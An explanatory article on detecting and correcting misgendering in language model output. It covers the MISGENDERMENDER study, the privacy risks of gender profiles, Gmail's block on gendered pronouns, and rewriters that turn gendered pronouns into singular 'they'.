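# Checking and Correcting Misgendering in Language Model Output, and Gender-Neutral Defaults

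## What misgendering in generated text is and where it can be caught

Misgendering means referring to a person with words that do not match the gender they identify with. Language models sometimes do this when they write summaries, biographies or emails about people. A related mistake is assigning a gender to someone when the model has no information about that person's gender. Researchers have been measuring both mistakes since the early 2020s and have more recently begun to test ways to prevent or correct them. Most of this work concerns English, and it uses a person's stated identity as the standard of correctness, which is politically disputed.

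An invented example shows the main kinds of error. Suppose a company uses a model to summarise its meetings. The attendance list for one meeting gives Robin's pronouns as they/them and Carla's as she/her. A supplier's engineer also spoke, and nothing in the transcript indicates the engineer's gender. The model produces this:

> Robin presented the draft budget and said he would finish it by Friday. The supplier's engineer asked for a later delivery date because his team is short of staff. Carla agreed to the new date, and they will call the client on Monday.

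Using "he" for Robin is misgendering, but words other than pronouns can misgender too. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024), in *MISGENDERMENDER*, count titles as well, and *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) adds nouns and inflections, the word endings that mark gender in many languages. Senko and Voigt (2025) also discuss deadnaming, the use of a transgender person's former name. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, annotated 2,400 generated passages by hand and found that some models, given a context in which Elizabeth's pronouns were he/him, wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl". Whether that is misgendering depends on Elizabeth's gender identity, and as Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) point out in *MISGENDERED*, nobody can infer a person's gender identity from their pronouns. Someone who uses "she" or "he" may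 be nonbinary (neither simply a man nor simply a woman), and someone who uses a rarer pronoun may not be. A checker with only a list of pronouns can therefore judge pronouns but has to guess about "girl".

Using "his" for the engineer is a gender assumption, because the output specifies a gender and the input doesn't. Some papers call this "gendering". The pronoun may be correct, but the model had no grounds for choosing it. Stereotypes about occupations and names are commonly suspected causes. Gender assumption also occurs outside written text. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) includes a test built from voice recordings, excluding any whose transcript contains a gendered pronoun. The researchers ask a model to describe the speaker's voice, including the speaker's age, because models often answer with a phrase like "in his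 twenties". They then record whether the answer used masculine pronouns, feminine pronouns, "they" or no pronoun. They call the result a misgendering rate, although the speaker has not stated any pronouns.

Calling Carla "they" is degendering, which means using neutral words for someone known to use gendered ones. The Substack author jessothomson also uses the term for what happens when trans women who use "she" are called "they". Researchers differ on whether degendering counts as misgendering. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach* treats neutral wording as misgendering when the system had access to the person's gendered pronouns. *ProText*, a test set from Apple (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), accepts neutral pronouns as correct output, but notes in a footnote that they may count as misgendering when a person has explicitly asked for gendered ones.

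### Pronoun sets and coreference

A pronoun set is all the grammatical forms of one pronoun. English pronouns have five forms, and people who state their pronouns usually give two or three and leave the reader to infer the rest.

| Form | Example of its place | he | she | they | xe | ze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | ___ called the client | he | she | they | xe | ze |
| Accusative | the client called ___ | him | her | them | xem | zir |
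| Dependent possessive | ___ budget | his | her | their | xyr | zir |
| Independent possessive | the budget is ___ | his | hers | theirs | xyrs | zirs |
| Reflexive | wrote it ___ (alone) | himself | herself | themself | xemself | zirself |

The last two columns show neopronouns, newer third-person pronouns that some people use because none of "he", "she" or "they" suits them. The 2023 benchmark by Hossain and colleagues covers eight neopronouns alongside "he", "she" and "they", but there are others. Other languages have them too, such as Swedish *hen*, which linguists were discussing in the 1960s and which the Swedish Academy added to its official glossary in 2015.

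The table also shows why swapping pronouns is harder than it looks. "Her" corresponds to "him" as an object and "his" as a possessive, so a program has to work out the grammatical role of each "her" to turn "I gave her her notes" into "I gave him his notes". "They" also takes a plural verb, so "she is" becomes "they are".

*Beyond She and He* (Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between using singular "they" for an unspecified person ("if a reader likes a book, they..."), for a particular nonbinary person, and for a particular person whose gender the writer wants to conceal. "They" is also the ordinary plural, and *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) identifies the resulting ambiguity as a difficulty for models. In the meeting summary, a reader who does not know Carla could easily conclude that the whole group will call the client on Monday.

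Working out who "they" is requires resolving coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same person. In the summary, "Robin" and "he" corefer in the first sentence, and "the supplier's engineer" and "his" corefer in the second. A search for masculine pronouns finds both words but doesn't identify whom they refer to. If the engineer were a man named Paul, "his" would be correct, but a search based on Robin's pronouns would still report it as an error.

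People also mistake whom a pronoun refers to. Hossain and colleagues paid annotators to label social media posts for *MISGENDERMENDER*. One post in a thread about the actor Ezra Miller, for whom neutral words are correct, used "she" for another user but was labeled "misgendering". After finding similar mistakes, the researchers rewrote their instructions and discarded the first round of labels.

### Why researchers treat it as an error and a harm

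Hossain and colleagues describe misgendering as "both a factual inaccuracy and a toxic act of identity erasure", and they treat detection much like fact-checking, with a record of the person's pronouns as the evidence. The charge of factual inaccuracy is easy to defend for the meeting summary, because even a reader who rejects self-identification as the standard can see that the attendance list had they/them for Robin and that the model wrote something else. The engineer's "his" is closer to an invented date or job title, because it has no basis in the transcript.

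The evidence of harm comes mostly from surveys about how people treat one another, not from studies of software. *Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada* (Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 1,091 nonbinary people to a 2019 national survey. Of these, 59% reported that others misgendered them daily, compared with 25% of the transgender men and women in the same survey. When asked how misgendering felt, 58% were very or quite upset, 25% were neutral, and 17% were not that upset or not upset at all.

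People's own reports support the claim that misgendering causes immediate distress, but the evidence for lasting ill health is much weaker, and any longer-term effect is small or uncertain. Jacobsen and colleagues compared people who experienced misgendering daily with those who experienced it weekly or monthly, adjusting for age, disability, income, social support and several other factors. The less frequent group scored 0.555 points lower on an anxiety scale from 0 to 20 (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 1.062). Depression and psychological well-being showed no significant difference. This surprised the researchers, given how upset the participants said they were. They suggest that the distress may be intense at the time and then fade, or that social support, which they had adjusted for, reduces it. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it also cannot show whether misgendering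 affects anxiety or anxiety affects how often people report misgendering.

How far this applies to generated text is a matter of judgement. Trans PULSE Canada's *Impact of Misgendering on Non Binary Peoples Health and Wellbeing in Canada* (2022), an earlier presentation from the same project, cautioned that intentional and accidental misgendering may have different effects, and a model's mistakes presumably feel more like accidents. The nearest parallel may be institutional paperwork. In *I don’t think I have been out of fight or flight. Ever*, a study of transgender people's experiences of inpatient psychiatric treatment, accidental misgendering arose most often from documentation and electronic records. One participant, a trans man, found the emergency nurses "really nice", but when he requested his documents, he saw that "they misgendered me everywhere". A model-written summary in a company's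 files could also misgender someone, who might not see it for months.

### Four points at which a developer can act

A developer can intervene before the model writes by putting an instruction in the prompt, which researchers often call a guardrail. It might tell the model to use a name or "they" for anyone whose pronouns the transcript does not give. This instruction requires no information about any specific person, and it could have prevented the engineer's "his". It helps with Robin and Carla only if the prompt also includes the attendance list. The model may not follow the instruction, so the developer has to check the output.

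Output validation systematically checks the finished text before a reader sees it. The software then passes the text, blocks it or sends it on for editing. The check needs something to compare the text with, such as a gender profile, which records a person's name, pronouns, gendered terms (such as "actor" or "actress") and any former name. With Robin's profile, a checker that resolves coreference correctly can detect that "he" is wrong.

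Nobody has a profile for the supplier's engineer, but a checker can use the source text instead. Kotek and colleagues compare a model's summary or rewrite with the text it started from. They accept output that uses pronouns fitting the gender cues in the input, neutral pronouns, or no pronouns. If the output adds a gendered pronoun that the input did not contain, they count it as a gender assumption. If it changes a gendered noun or pronoun so that it refers to a different gender, they count it as misgendering. A checker using this rule can flag the engineer's "his" without anyone knowing who the engineer is. It would not flag Carla's "they", because the rule always accepts neutral pronouns. Kotek and colleagues propose amending the rule for texts in which people have stated a preference. A checker can catch degendering only if it has Carla's pronouns and the developer has decided that neutral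 words can be wrong.

Editing requires the most information. The editor, human or automatic, has to find the wrong word, know whom it refers to and know what to replace it with. Robin's profile gives the pronoun "they", but there is no correct gendered pronoun to insert for the engineer, so the editor can only make the wording gender-neutral. Whether to edit also depends on whose text it is. Hossain and colleagues propose correcting text that a model generated but only detecting misgendering in social media posts, based on their survey of 33 gender-diverse people in the United States.

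The remaining option is a neutral fallback, which requires no knowledge of the person. The software repeats the name or noun ("because the engineer's team is short of staff") or uses singular "they". This rule can be written into an instruction or applied as the last step of an edit when the profile is missing. If the software applied it to everyone in the meeting, the engineer's sentence would be neutral and Robin would happen to get the right pronoun, but the software would make the same mistake about Carla that the model made. A neutral default in the stricter sense avoids this by using a person's pronouns whenever there is evidence of them, so it again needs a profile or a source text. The fallback is also harder to apply in languages that, unlike English, mark gender on adjectives or verbs, because replacing the pronoun may leave the gender visible elsewhere in the sentence.

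### Precision, recall and F1

Studies of checkers report three standard measures. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences, 10 of which misgender someone, and a checker flags 20 sentences. Eight of those do misgender someone, and the other 12 are false alarms.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. F1 combines the two in a single figure:

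F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With these numbers, F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2, or about 53%. This is below the simple average of 60% because F1 is closer to the lower of the two values, so a checker cannot get a good score by flagging everything.

Accuracy, the share of all sentences that the checker classifies correctly, is a poor measure when misgendering is rare. The checker in the example is 86% accurate, but a checker that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate and find no misgendering.

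Whether precision or recall matters more depends on what happens after a sentence is flagged. If the software edits every flagged sentence automatically, low precision makes it rewrite a lot of text that was fine. If a person reviews the flags, low recall is the bigger problem, because false alarms waste only the reviewer's time, while the sentences the checker missed never reach the reviewer.

Checking for words without checking whom they refer to can produce many false alarms. Hossain and colleagues tested a simple word rule on 1,199 posts from X about transgender and nonbinary public figures. It flagged any post that contained the person's former name, or a gendered word or pronoun that did not fit the person's profile, no matter whom the word referred to. The rule found 78 of the 81 posts that actually misgendered the person (96.3% recall), but it also flagged about 265 posts that did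 not (22.7% precision).

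## Checking text against a person's stated pronouns

The word rule that raised about 265 false alarms was the simplest of several checkers that Hossain and colleagues compared in *MISGENDERMENDER*. The project covers both parts of output validation, detecting misgendering and correcting it, using each person's gender profile as the standard. The researchers first surveyed the people such software is meant to help, and the answers shaped the rest of the design.

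### What the survey respondents wanted

The survey was an anonymous online form for adults in the United States who do not identify with the gender recorded at their birth or who have changed the gendered words they use for themselves. Hossain and colleagues recruited participants through Queer in AI, the International Society of Non-binary Scientists and social media. Of the 33 people who answered, 27 identified as nonbinary and 7 as transgender women (the categories overlapped). Thirty-one used they/them and only two used he/him, so there were probably few trans men. Nineteen rated their familiarity with language technology as moderate or high. A sample this small and narrow can't show what gender-diverse people in general want, and the researchers treat the answers as a collection of views.

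Most respondents had experienced misgendering on social media, and about a quarter had experienced it in news articles, biographies and AI-generated content. More than three quarters wanted software to detect it in all of these places. About two thirds wanted automatic correction in AI-generated content, news and biographies, but only half wanted it on social media, where slightly more preferred to have the post hidden or deleted.

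The written comments explain some of this disagreement. Some respondents wanted only detection, so that they could interpret the original themselves. Others would hide misgendering intended as a political statement and correct the rest. One argument against editing users' posts was that it could violate the First Amendment. That legal point is doubtful because the amendment restricts the government, not private companies, but a platform that rewrote posts would still be attributing to users words they didn't write.

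In their answers about language models, respondents suggested that models should filter out or correct misgendering (output validation), and that they could use names or default to "they" when necessary. Neutral wording would then be a fallback, which is a more modest idea than rewriting every gendered pronoun as "they". Even this may not please everyone. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) studied gender-diverse people's views of ChatGPT, including its answers to prompts about a "person" of unstated gender. Some nonbinary and transgender participants liked the neutrality of these answers, and others felt that it overlooked the complexities of being nonbinary.

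Several respondents objected to using software to correct misgendering at all. They thought that no software could represent preferences that are fluid and depend on the situation, and that any attempt would impose a rigid view of gender. Correcting text also does nothing about the people who misgender others, and it might hide who they are. If software silently fixed a hostile colleague's messages, the recipient could mistake that colleague for an ally.

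Respondents also feared censorship. People who write about transgender lives use many of the words that a checker looks for, so an overly strict filter could remove their writing. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) lends this concern some support, as it reports a broadly similar bias in a related task.

### The risks of keeping gender profiles

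All the pronoun-aware checkers in the study depend on a gender profile, and a collection of profiles is dangerous if the wrong people get it. The survey respondents specifically mentioned that it could reveal someone's gender identity without their consent (outing) or help hostile people find targets.

Outing can happen even when the profile is accurate. Suppose Robin uses they/them with colleagues but not in job applications. Software that "corrected" Robin's application documents to match the company profile would out Robin to a stranger. Respondents gave similar cases, such as using neopronouns in LGBTQ+ spaces and they/them elsewhere, or wanting corrections in academic citations but not in job-search materials. Profiles would therefore need separate entries for different settings, which those in *MISGENDERMENDER* lack, and the checker would have to identify each text's setting.

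Storing less information reduces the privacy risk a little. Hossain and colleagues gave the prompted models each person's name, pronouns, gendered terms and former name, but left out the person's gender identity because the task didn't require it. But a former name still strongly suggests that someone is transgender, and a checker can't detect deadnaming without it. If the checker runs on another company's model, the profile also goes to that company with every request.

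*Validation of a Methodology to Investigate Care Inequities for Transgender Patients* concludes that tools for extracting data from electronic health records can accurately identify transgender and gender-diverse patients, so someone who wanted to find transgender people would not necessarily need a special database. The paper's purpose was to study unequal care, but a ready-made table of gender profiles would make the same search easier for people with harmful purposes.

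Filling in profiles from existing records instead of asking people can introduce the wrong pronouns. *When algorithms infer gender*, which examines software that does this with health records, warns that mistakes in the records cause the software to misclassify people. It cites one study in which 22.6% of discharge letters contained misgendering or deadnaming. If a profile took the wrong pronouns from such a letter, the checker would flag correct text.

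Even an accurate profile does not prevent errors if nobody checks the text against it. One participant in *Experiences of Transgender People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records, a Qualitative Study* reported that psychiatric clinicians used the wrong words in every note "despite having my pronouns listed at the top".

Hossain and colleagues limited the danger in their work by including only public figures who had openly declared their gender identity. They recommend that any future system store data securely, obtain informed consent, strictly follow each person's current preferences, and let people join or leave at any time. They also prohibit using their dataset for censorship, profiling or predicting anyone's gender, and ask developers not to build production systems with it.

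### The 30 people and 3,790 texts

In the task, a detector compares a text about a person with that person's profile. If the text misgenders them and comes from a source that is appropriate to edit, an editor rewrites it. The researchers left social media posts unedited because of survey comments about free speech, censorship, false allyship and the right to interpret offensive content. They did edit model-generated text, where a correction does not interfere with anyone's speech.

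The researchers searched Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and took the ten most prominent people in each of three groups (nonbinary people, trans men and trans women). They copied each person's pronouns from Wikidata, or from Wikipedia if Wikidata listed none. All 30 people use "she", "he" or "they", so the dataset provides no evidence about neopronouns, although three of the survey respondents used them.

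The researchers inferred two other fields, and both inferences can fail. They assigned feminine terms to anyone who uses "she", masculine terms to anyone who uses "he" and neutral terms to anyone who uses "they", but pronouns alone don't establish whether words like "girl" and "woman" are right for someone. They also recorded a birth name as a deadname whenever it differed from the current name. This rule cannot distinguish a name that someone abandoned on transitioning from the legal name of someone with a stage name, so it labeled the rapper Lil Uzi Vert's birth name a deadname. The entries can also contain simple errors. The paper's opening example lists Elliot Page's gendered terms as masculine and neutral, but two later examples list them as feminine. This may only be a printing error, because GPT-4's explanation in one of those examples refers to masculine and neutral terms. In a working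 system, the same error would make a checker flag correct sentences.

The social media texts are posts from X and YouTube comments that the researchers found by searching for each person's current name and, where there was one, former name. GPT-4, Google's PaLM and the open model Vicuna wrote the remaining texts, in response to prompts that made misgendering and near-misses likely. One prompt requested a five-sentence biography focused on a man or woman in the person's life, and the researchers chose the gender whose words would be wrong for the person. A biography of Page would therefore centre on a woman and could contain many uses of "she" that correctly refer to her. Other prompts requested a single sentence of one of these kinds:

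- The writer used to think of the person as, for example, a "he-man", but no longer does.
- The sentence asks whether the person is one, and answers yes or no.
- The writer agrees or disagrees with people who think so.
- The sentence applies a misspelled gendered word to the person.

Three paid annotators labeled each text, with 87.4% agreement. Under their instructions, any pronoun outside the profile counted as misgendering, so calling Carla "they" would count. Neutral nouns such as "person" did not count, nor did gendered words that described only the person's past. The researchers removed texts that were not about the person, which makes the test easier than real use, where software must first match each text to the right profile.

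The final dataset has 1,199 X posts, 1,559 YouTube comments and 1,032 model-generated sentences. Misgendering occurs in 6.8% of the posts, about 22% of the comments and 25.5% (263) of the generated sentences. The last figure results from the prompts and is not an estimate of how often models misgender people in ordinary use.

### How each detector works

The plain word list flags any unsuitable word or former name, no matter whom it refers to. It needs only a table of pronouns and a table of gendered words with feminine, masculine and neutral versions in each row ("sister", "brother", "sibling"). On the model-generated sentences, it found about 238 of the 263 errors (90.5% recall) but also flagged about 515 of the 769 correct sentences, so its precision was 31.6%. Most of these false alarms occurred because the biographies were full of other people's pronouns. The list can also miss errors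 that contain typos, as it did with a sentence that called Lil Uzi Vert a "broither".

Adding coreference is meant to remove the false alarms. A program called fastcoref groups expressions that refer to the same person or thing, and the checker flags an unsuitable word only if it is in the same group as the person's name. It still flags the former name wherever it appears. On the model-generated sentences, this halved the false alarms to about 251, but the checker then found only 190 of the errors because fastcoref often grouped words wrongly. The trade-off was worse on X posts, where false alarms fell from about 265 to about 116, but the number of errors found fell from 78 to 42 out of 81, and F1 dropped slightly. On YouTube, the coreference version's reported precision and recall imply that it flagged more texts than the plain list, although under the rules as described it can flag only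 texts that the plain list also flags.

The toxicity scorer, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit, does not use a person's profile. It scores text for general toxicity and for attacks on someone's identity, and the researchers flagged anything that scored above 0.75. On the model-generated sentences, neither score caught any of the 263 errors. Accuracy was still 74.5% because that share of the sentences contained no error. The sentences were polite, and Perspective detected misgendering only when it accompanied some other form of abuse. Even "It's a she!!", a YouTube comment about Chaz Bono, a trans man, did not reach the threshold. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active only until December 31, 2026.

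The prompted models received instructions similar to those for the human annotators, along with the person's profile and five worked examples. Each example gave a short explanation before its answer, which encourages the model to reason before it decides. The models checked biographies one sentence at a time, with the preceding sentences as context.

The table gives precision, recall and F1 on the model-generated sentences, and F1 alone on social media. All figures are percentages.

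| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, X posts | F1, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 31.6 | 90.5 | 46.9 | 36.7 | 72.6 |
| Word list with coreference | 43.1 | 72.2 | 54.0 | 35.1 | 66.4 |
| Perspective, toxicity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4 | 42.7 | 80.6 | 55.9 | 62.6 | 85.3 |
| PaLM | 36.1 | 79.5 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 72.9 |
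| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 31.8 | 72.6 | 44.3 | 19.2 | 51.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 28.5 | 84.0 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 41.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 22.6 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 12.2 |

GPT-4 had the highest F1 on all three kinds of text, but on model-generated sentences, which matter most for output validation, it was less than two points ahead of the word list with coreference. A developer who didn't want to send profiles to an outside company would have lost little by using that method instead. A checker that simply flagged every sentence would have 25.5% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 40.6%. Mixtral and Llama-2 barely exceeded that baseline, and Gemma was far below it.

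### Quotations, questions and past beliefs

Many of GPT-4's published errors involve sentences that mention a wrong description of someone without endorsing it. One X post quoted the statement that a woman had become "a man named Elliot Page" to discuss whether it made philosophical sense. GPT-4 flagged the post because the quotation contained "woman" and Page's former name. It also flagged a sentence saying that the writer no longer thought of Lil Uzi Vert, who uses neutral pronouns, as a "he-man", even though the writer was rejecting that description.

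Misgendering can be harder to judge in a question. GPT-4 flagged the post "Do you think Buck Angel should go to the womens changing room?" as implying that Angel, a trans man, is a woman. The annotators disagreed. The writer may have expected the answer "obviously not", because Angel is a man. But a hostile writer could have used the same words, so a checker given only one post may not have enough information to decide.

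These mistakes would matter in business documents too. Suppose a summary reported that a client had called Robin "the gentleman from finance" and that Robin had objected. The summary is accurate and does not misgender Robin, but it contains a masculine noun for Robin. If a checker flagged the noun and an editor replaced "gentleman" with "person", readers could not tell what Robin had objected to.

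Coreference errors also caused GPT-4 to miss misgendering. The writer of one post insulted Ezra Miller, who uses neutral terms, and then said that otherwise "he would make a decent Flash". GPT-4's explanation was that the post contained no masculine or feminine words for Miller, although "he" could hardly refer to anyone else.

The researchers deliberately generated sentences with questions, past beliefs and disagreements, so these are much more common in the test than in most summaries or emails. This probably explains part of the gap between GPT-4's F1 of 55.9% on model-generated sentences and 85.3% on YouTube comments. The lower score is more useful for predicting GPT-4's performance on difficult language than on routine documents.

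### Correcting the sentences

Hossain and colleagues compared two editors. The rule-based editor replaces a former name with the current one, then replaces unsuitable pronouns, using a grammar-tagging program to help choose the right form. It then adjusts the verbs to match and replaces other gendered words with suitable ones from the table. The other editor is GPT-4, given the person's profile and prompted to rewrite the sentence with minimal changes. The researchers ran both editors only on model-generated sentences that the annotators had labeled as misgendering, and three people judged each result.

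GPT-4 removed the misgendering in 97.0% of its edits and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%, compared with 78.7% and 28.1% for the rule-based editor.

Rule-based editing can make a sentence worse. In one example, the writer called the model Andreja Pejić, who uses feminine terms, by her former name and disagreed with people who might think of her as a man. Only the name was wrong, and GPT-4 changed only the name. The rule-based editor also changed "man" to "woman", so the writer now disagreed with people who might think of Pejić as a woman. The edited sentence misgendered her even though every word in it matched her profile.

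GPT-4's unnecessary edits were rarer, but some of them changed the facts. One sentence about Andreas Krieger, who uses masculine terms, described a "feminine figure" in Krieger's art and the qualities of women. GPT-4 rewrote it to describe a "masculine figure" in Krieger's story and "his unique journey". Annotators had labeled another sentence, about a woman who "was born in 1846" and worked as a missionary in China, as misgendering Elliot Page. GPT-4 changed "she" to "he" and added a sentence about Page's film career, so the text appeared to state that Page was born in 1846. The annotators recorded this as a successful correction with unnecessary edits. However, "she" may well have referred to someone else, because the biography prompt had asked about a woman in Page's life. If so, the annotators had mislabeled the sentence, and GPT-4 replaced a correct pronoun, creating a false statement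 about Page.

### What the whole pipeline would do

The editor's 97% was measured on sentences that people had already identified as wrong. In a real system the detector would choose the sentences, so 97% is not the share of errors that a complete system would fix. The effect of relying on the detector can be estimated for GPT-4 from the published figures.

With 80.6% recall, GPT-4 caught about 212 of the 263 misgendering sentences and missed 51. Its precision was 42.7%, so it must have flagged about 496 sentences, including 284 false alarms.

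| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misgendering | 212 | 51 | 263 |
| No misgendering | 284 | 485 | 769 |
| Total | 496 | 536 | 1,032 |

If the editor then fixed 97% of the 212 sentences, it would correct about 206, or 78% of the original 263, and leave 57 misgendering sentences. A better editor would hardly help, because even a perfect one could correct only the 80.6% that the detector caught.

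Less is known about what the editor would do to the 284 false alarms, which are already correct and make up more than half of the sentences it would receive. Nobody has measured this, because the 4.6% rate of unnecessary changes comes from sentences that did need a correction. Hossain and colleagues also state in the editor's prompt that the sentence "contains misgendering", so a model that follows instructions may look for something to change. If it damaged one in five of the correct sentences, it would damage 57, as many as the misgendering sentences left in the text. A developer could instead ask the editor to return a sentence unchanged if it finds no error, but the researchers did not test such a prompt.

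Having a person review the flags would avoid most of this damage, but the reviewer would have to read 496 of the 1,032 sentences, nearly half the text.

Easier text would produce fewer false alarms. On X posts, GPT-4 flagged only about 53 of the 1,118 correct posts, or 4.7%. But misgendering is likely to be rarer in ordinary documents than in this dataset. If 20 of every 1,000 sentences misgendered someone and GPT-4 performed as it did on X, it would catch about 15 of the 20 and raise about 46 false alarms, so three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

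### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4 and the other models in the study are now several generations old. Newer models appear to have no published results on *MISGENDERMENDER*, so the published scores can't be used to judge how well a checker would work today. Tang and colleagues updated the separate 2023 pronoun benchmark in 2025, but it tests how models use and interpret pronouns, not how well they check a finished text against a profile.

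Coreference, one cause of GPT-4's errors, has probably become less of a problem. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people and more than 40 combinations of models and prompts classify 174 uses of "they" from Reddit as referring to a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, classified 94.5% correctly, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the annotators with a background in language study. Only one person scored higher than Kimi K3. The model's hardest category was singular "they" for a specific person, which is the use a checker needs to recognize for someone like Robin. Hartmann had also removed posts in which the meaning of "they" was ambiguous.

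GPT-5 was less accurate when it looked up the surrounding discussion (84%) than when it relied on the Reddit comment alone (94%). This may be partly because it looked up the discussion for harder cases, but Hartmann also suggests that the extra material led to errors. A checker for long documents could have the same problem.

Results were weaker on a task closer to output validation, though the model was older. Kotek and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify which pronouns a rewritten text used for its main character, and compared 2,553 of its answers with human labels. The overall F1 score was 0.71, and the lowest was 0.54, for texts that used no pronoun for the main character. The researchers attribute that low score to the presence of other characters with pronouns. They recommend that people review all the results.

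In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) tested text classifiers on medical records. These programs learn from labeled examples and do not need a prompt. They labeled 366 notes about transgender and other gender-diverse patients from a Boston hospital and found misgendering in 152. Because they had no separate patient profiles, they counted misgendering only when the note itself made the patient's gender clear and the clinician then used words that did not fit it.

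Xue and colleagues' main classifiers looked for stigmatizing language in general, including descriptions of patients as difficult or unreliable. The best one was 82.8% accurate when misgendering counted as stigmatizing and 88.1% accurate when it did not, with F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.82. The difference in accuracy suggests that misgendering is harder to detect than other stigmatizing language, but the F1 scores are much closer, and some of the difference probably arises because fewer notes are stigmatizing when misgendering doesn't count. The researchers did not test large generative models, partly because sending patient notes to them raises the same privacy problem as sending gender profiles.

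## Blocking gendered pronouns or rewriting them as singular they

To check text against gender profiles, a developer has to collect people's pronouns and store them securely. Blocking and rewriting avoid this by treating everyone alike. Software can block gendered pronouns as the model generates text, or change every "he" and "she" to singular "they" afterward.

### Gmail's block on gendered suggestions

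Smart Compose is a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types. In January 2018, before its release, a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the software suggested "Do you want to meet him?", assuming the investor was a man. Gmail product manager Paul Lambert described the incident in Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a Reuters report from November 2018. *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), a paper by the feature's engineers, describes a similar assumption: when the user was meeting a nurse, the software suggested "her".

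About 15 engineers and designers worked on the feature. They tried several workarounds but found none that was free of bias or worthwhile, so they removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun. Google told Mashable that it had taken measures against the problem before the public launch in May 2018, so the block was probably there from the start, although it wasn't reported until November.

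Users lost little from the ban, which Lambert said affected fewer than 1% of the cases where Smart Compose would have made a suggestion. Someone who typed "I love" could still be offered "you" or "it", but not "him" or "her". The ban blocked correct pronouns as well as wrong ones, so a user replying to a message that called Carla "she" had to type "her" unaided, which took a few extra keystrokes.

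Blocking works in this setting because a person is there to finish the sentence. A meeting summary has nobody to do that, so software that deleted "he" from "Robin said he would finish it by Friday" would have to put something else there. Global News also reported that Agolo, a start-up whose software summarised business documents, had a related problem in 2018. The software could not always match a pronoun to the right name, so it copied several sentences from the document to give readers more context, which made the summaries longer.

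Blocking pronouns also does not remove gendered nouns. In 2018, predictive keyboards from Google and Apple still offered "policeman" to complete "police". Google extended the pronoun rule to Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made answers to messages, and LinkedIn said it avoided gendered pronouns in its version of that feature.

It is unclear whether Gmail's rule still applies. Google's current help page, *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, still lists the feature as available in English, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. It warns generally that language models can reflect human biases but doesn't mention pronouns. The rule may matter less now because Gmail also has Help me write, which drafts whole emails and can't simply stop at a pronoun when the email is about a colleague. Sood (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* that Google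 was extending Help me write to more workplace and school accounts in November 2026.

### One sentence through a rewriter

*They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) and *NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) each describe a program that replaces gendered pronouns instead of withholding them. Both programs rewrite English sentences containing "he" or "she" to use singular "they". A general-purpose model can now do this from a short prompt, so the programs are mainly of historical interest, but they show what the task involves.

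Neither group set out to correct misgendering. Sun and colleagues were thinking of translation from languages such as Turkish, whose pronouns do not indicate gender, and of writing aids that could make job advertisements less gendered, for example.

Here is an invented sentence that contains most of the difficulties:

> The chairwoman says she has lost her notes, so Paul is lending her his.

The rules in *NeuTral Rewriter* would handle it like this:

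1. A program called Stanza labels each word's part of speech and works out how the words depend on one another. This matters because "her" can become "their" or "them", and "his" can become "their" or "theirs". The first "her" belongs to "notes", so it should become "their". The second is the object of "lending", so it should become "them". "His" has no noun after it, so it should become "theirs". Part-of-speech labels are the same for both uses of "his", so the program needs the dependencies to distinguish them.
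2. The program replaces the pronouns, which gives "they has lost their notes, so Paul is lending them theirs".
3. A grammar checker, LanguageTool, changes "they has" to "they have". It should leave "says" and "is" alone, because their subjects are the chairwoman and Paul.
4. If the user has chosen this option, the program also replaces gendered nouns from a list that follows European Parliament guidelines. "Chairwoman" becomes "chairperson". The list also changes "actress" to "actor" and "freshman" to "first-year student".

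> The chairperson says they have lost their notes, so Paul is lending them theirs.

The result is grammatical, but the reader has to work out whose notes "theirs" refers to. Sun and colleagues avoided such sentences by limiting their task to one person per sentence.

Their algorithm also resolves "her" differently, by writing one version of the sentence with "their" and one with "them". It uses the language model GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of each, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, and keeps the version with the lower perplexity. It should therefore choose "lost their notes" over "lost them notes". It also uses a parser to find verbs whose subject is "he" or "she" and changes only those to the plural form.

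### Training data and scores

Each group also trained a neural network to do the whole rewrite in one step. Such a network learns from pairs of gendered and neutral sentences, but hardly any such pairs existed, so the researchers made them by running their own rules on ordinary gendered sentences. Sun and colleagues therefore reported that they needed no human-labelled training data, although people wrote the correct answers for the test.

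Sun and colleagues started with 100 million Wikipedia sentences and kept the 15 million that had either masculine or feminine pronouns but not both. They added versions with the gender swapped, as well as sentences that needed no change, so that the network would learn to leave such sentences unchanged. Vanmassenhove and colleagues used 2,259,386 sentences from Reddit.

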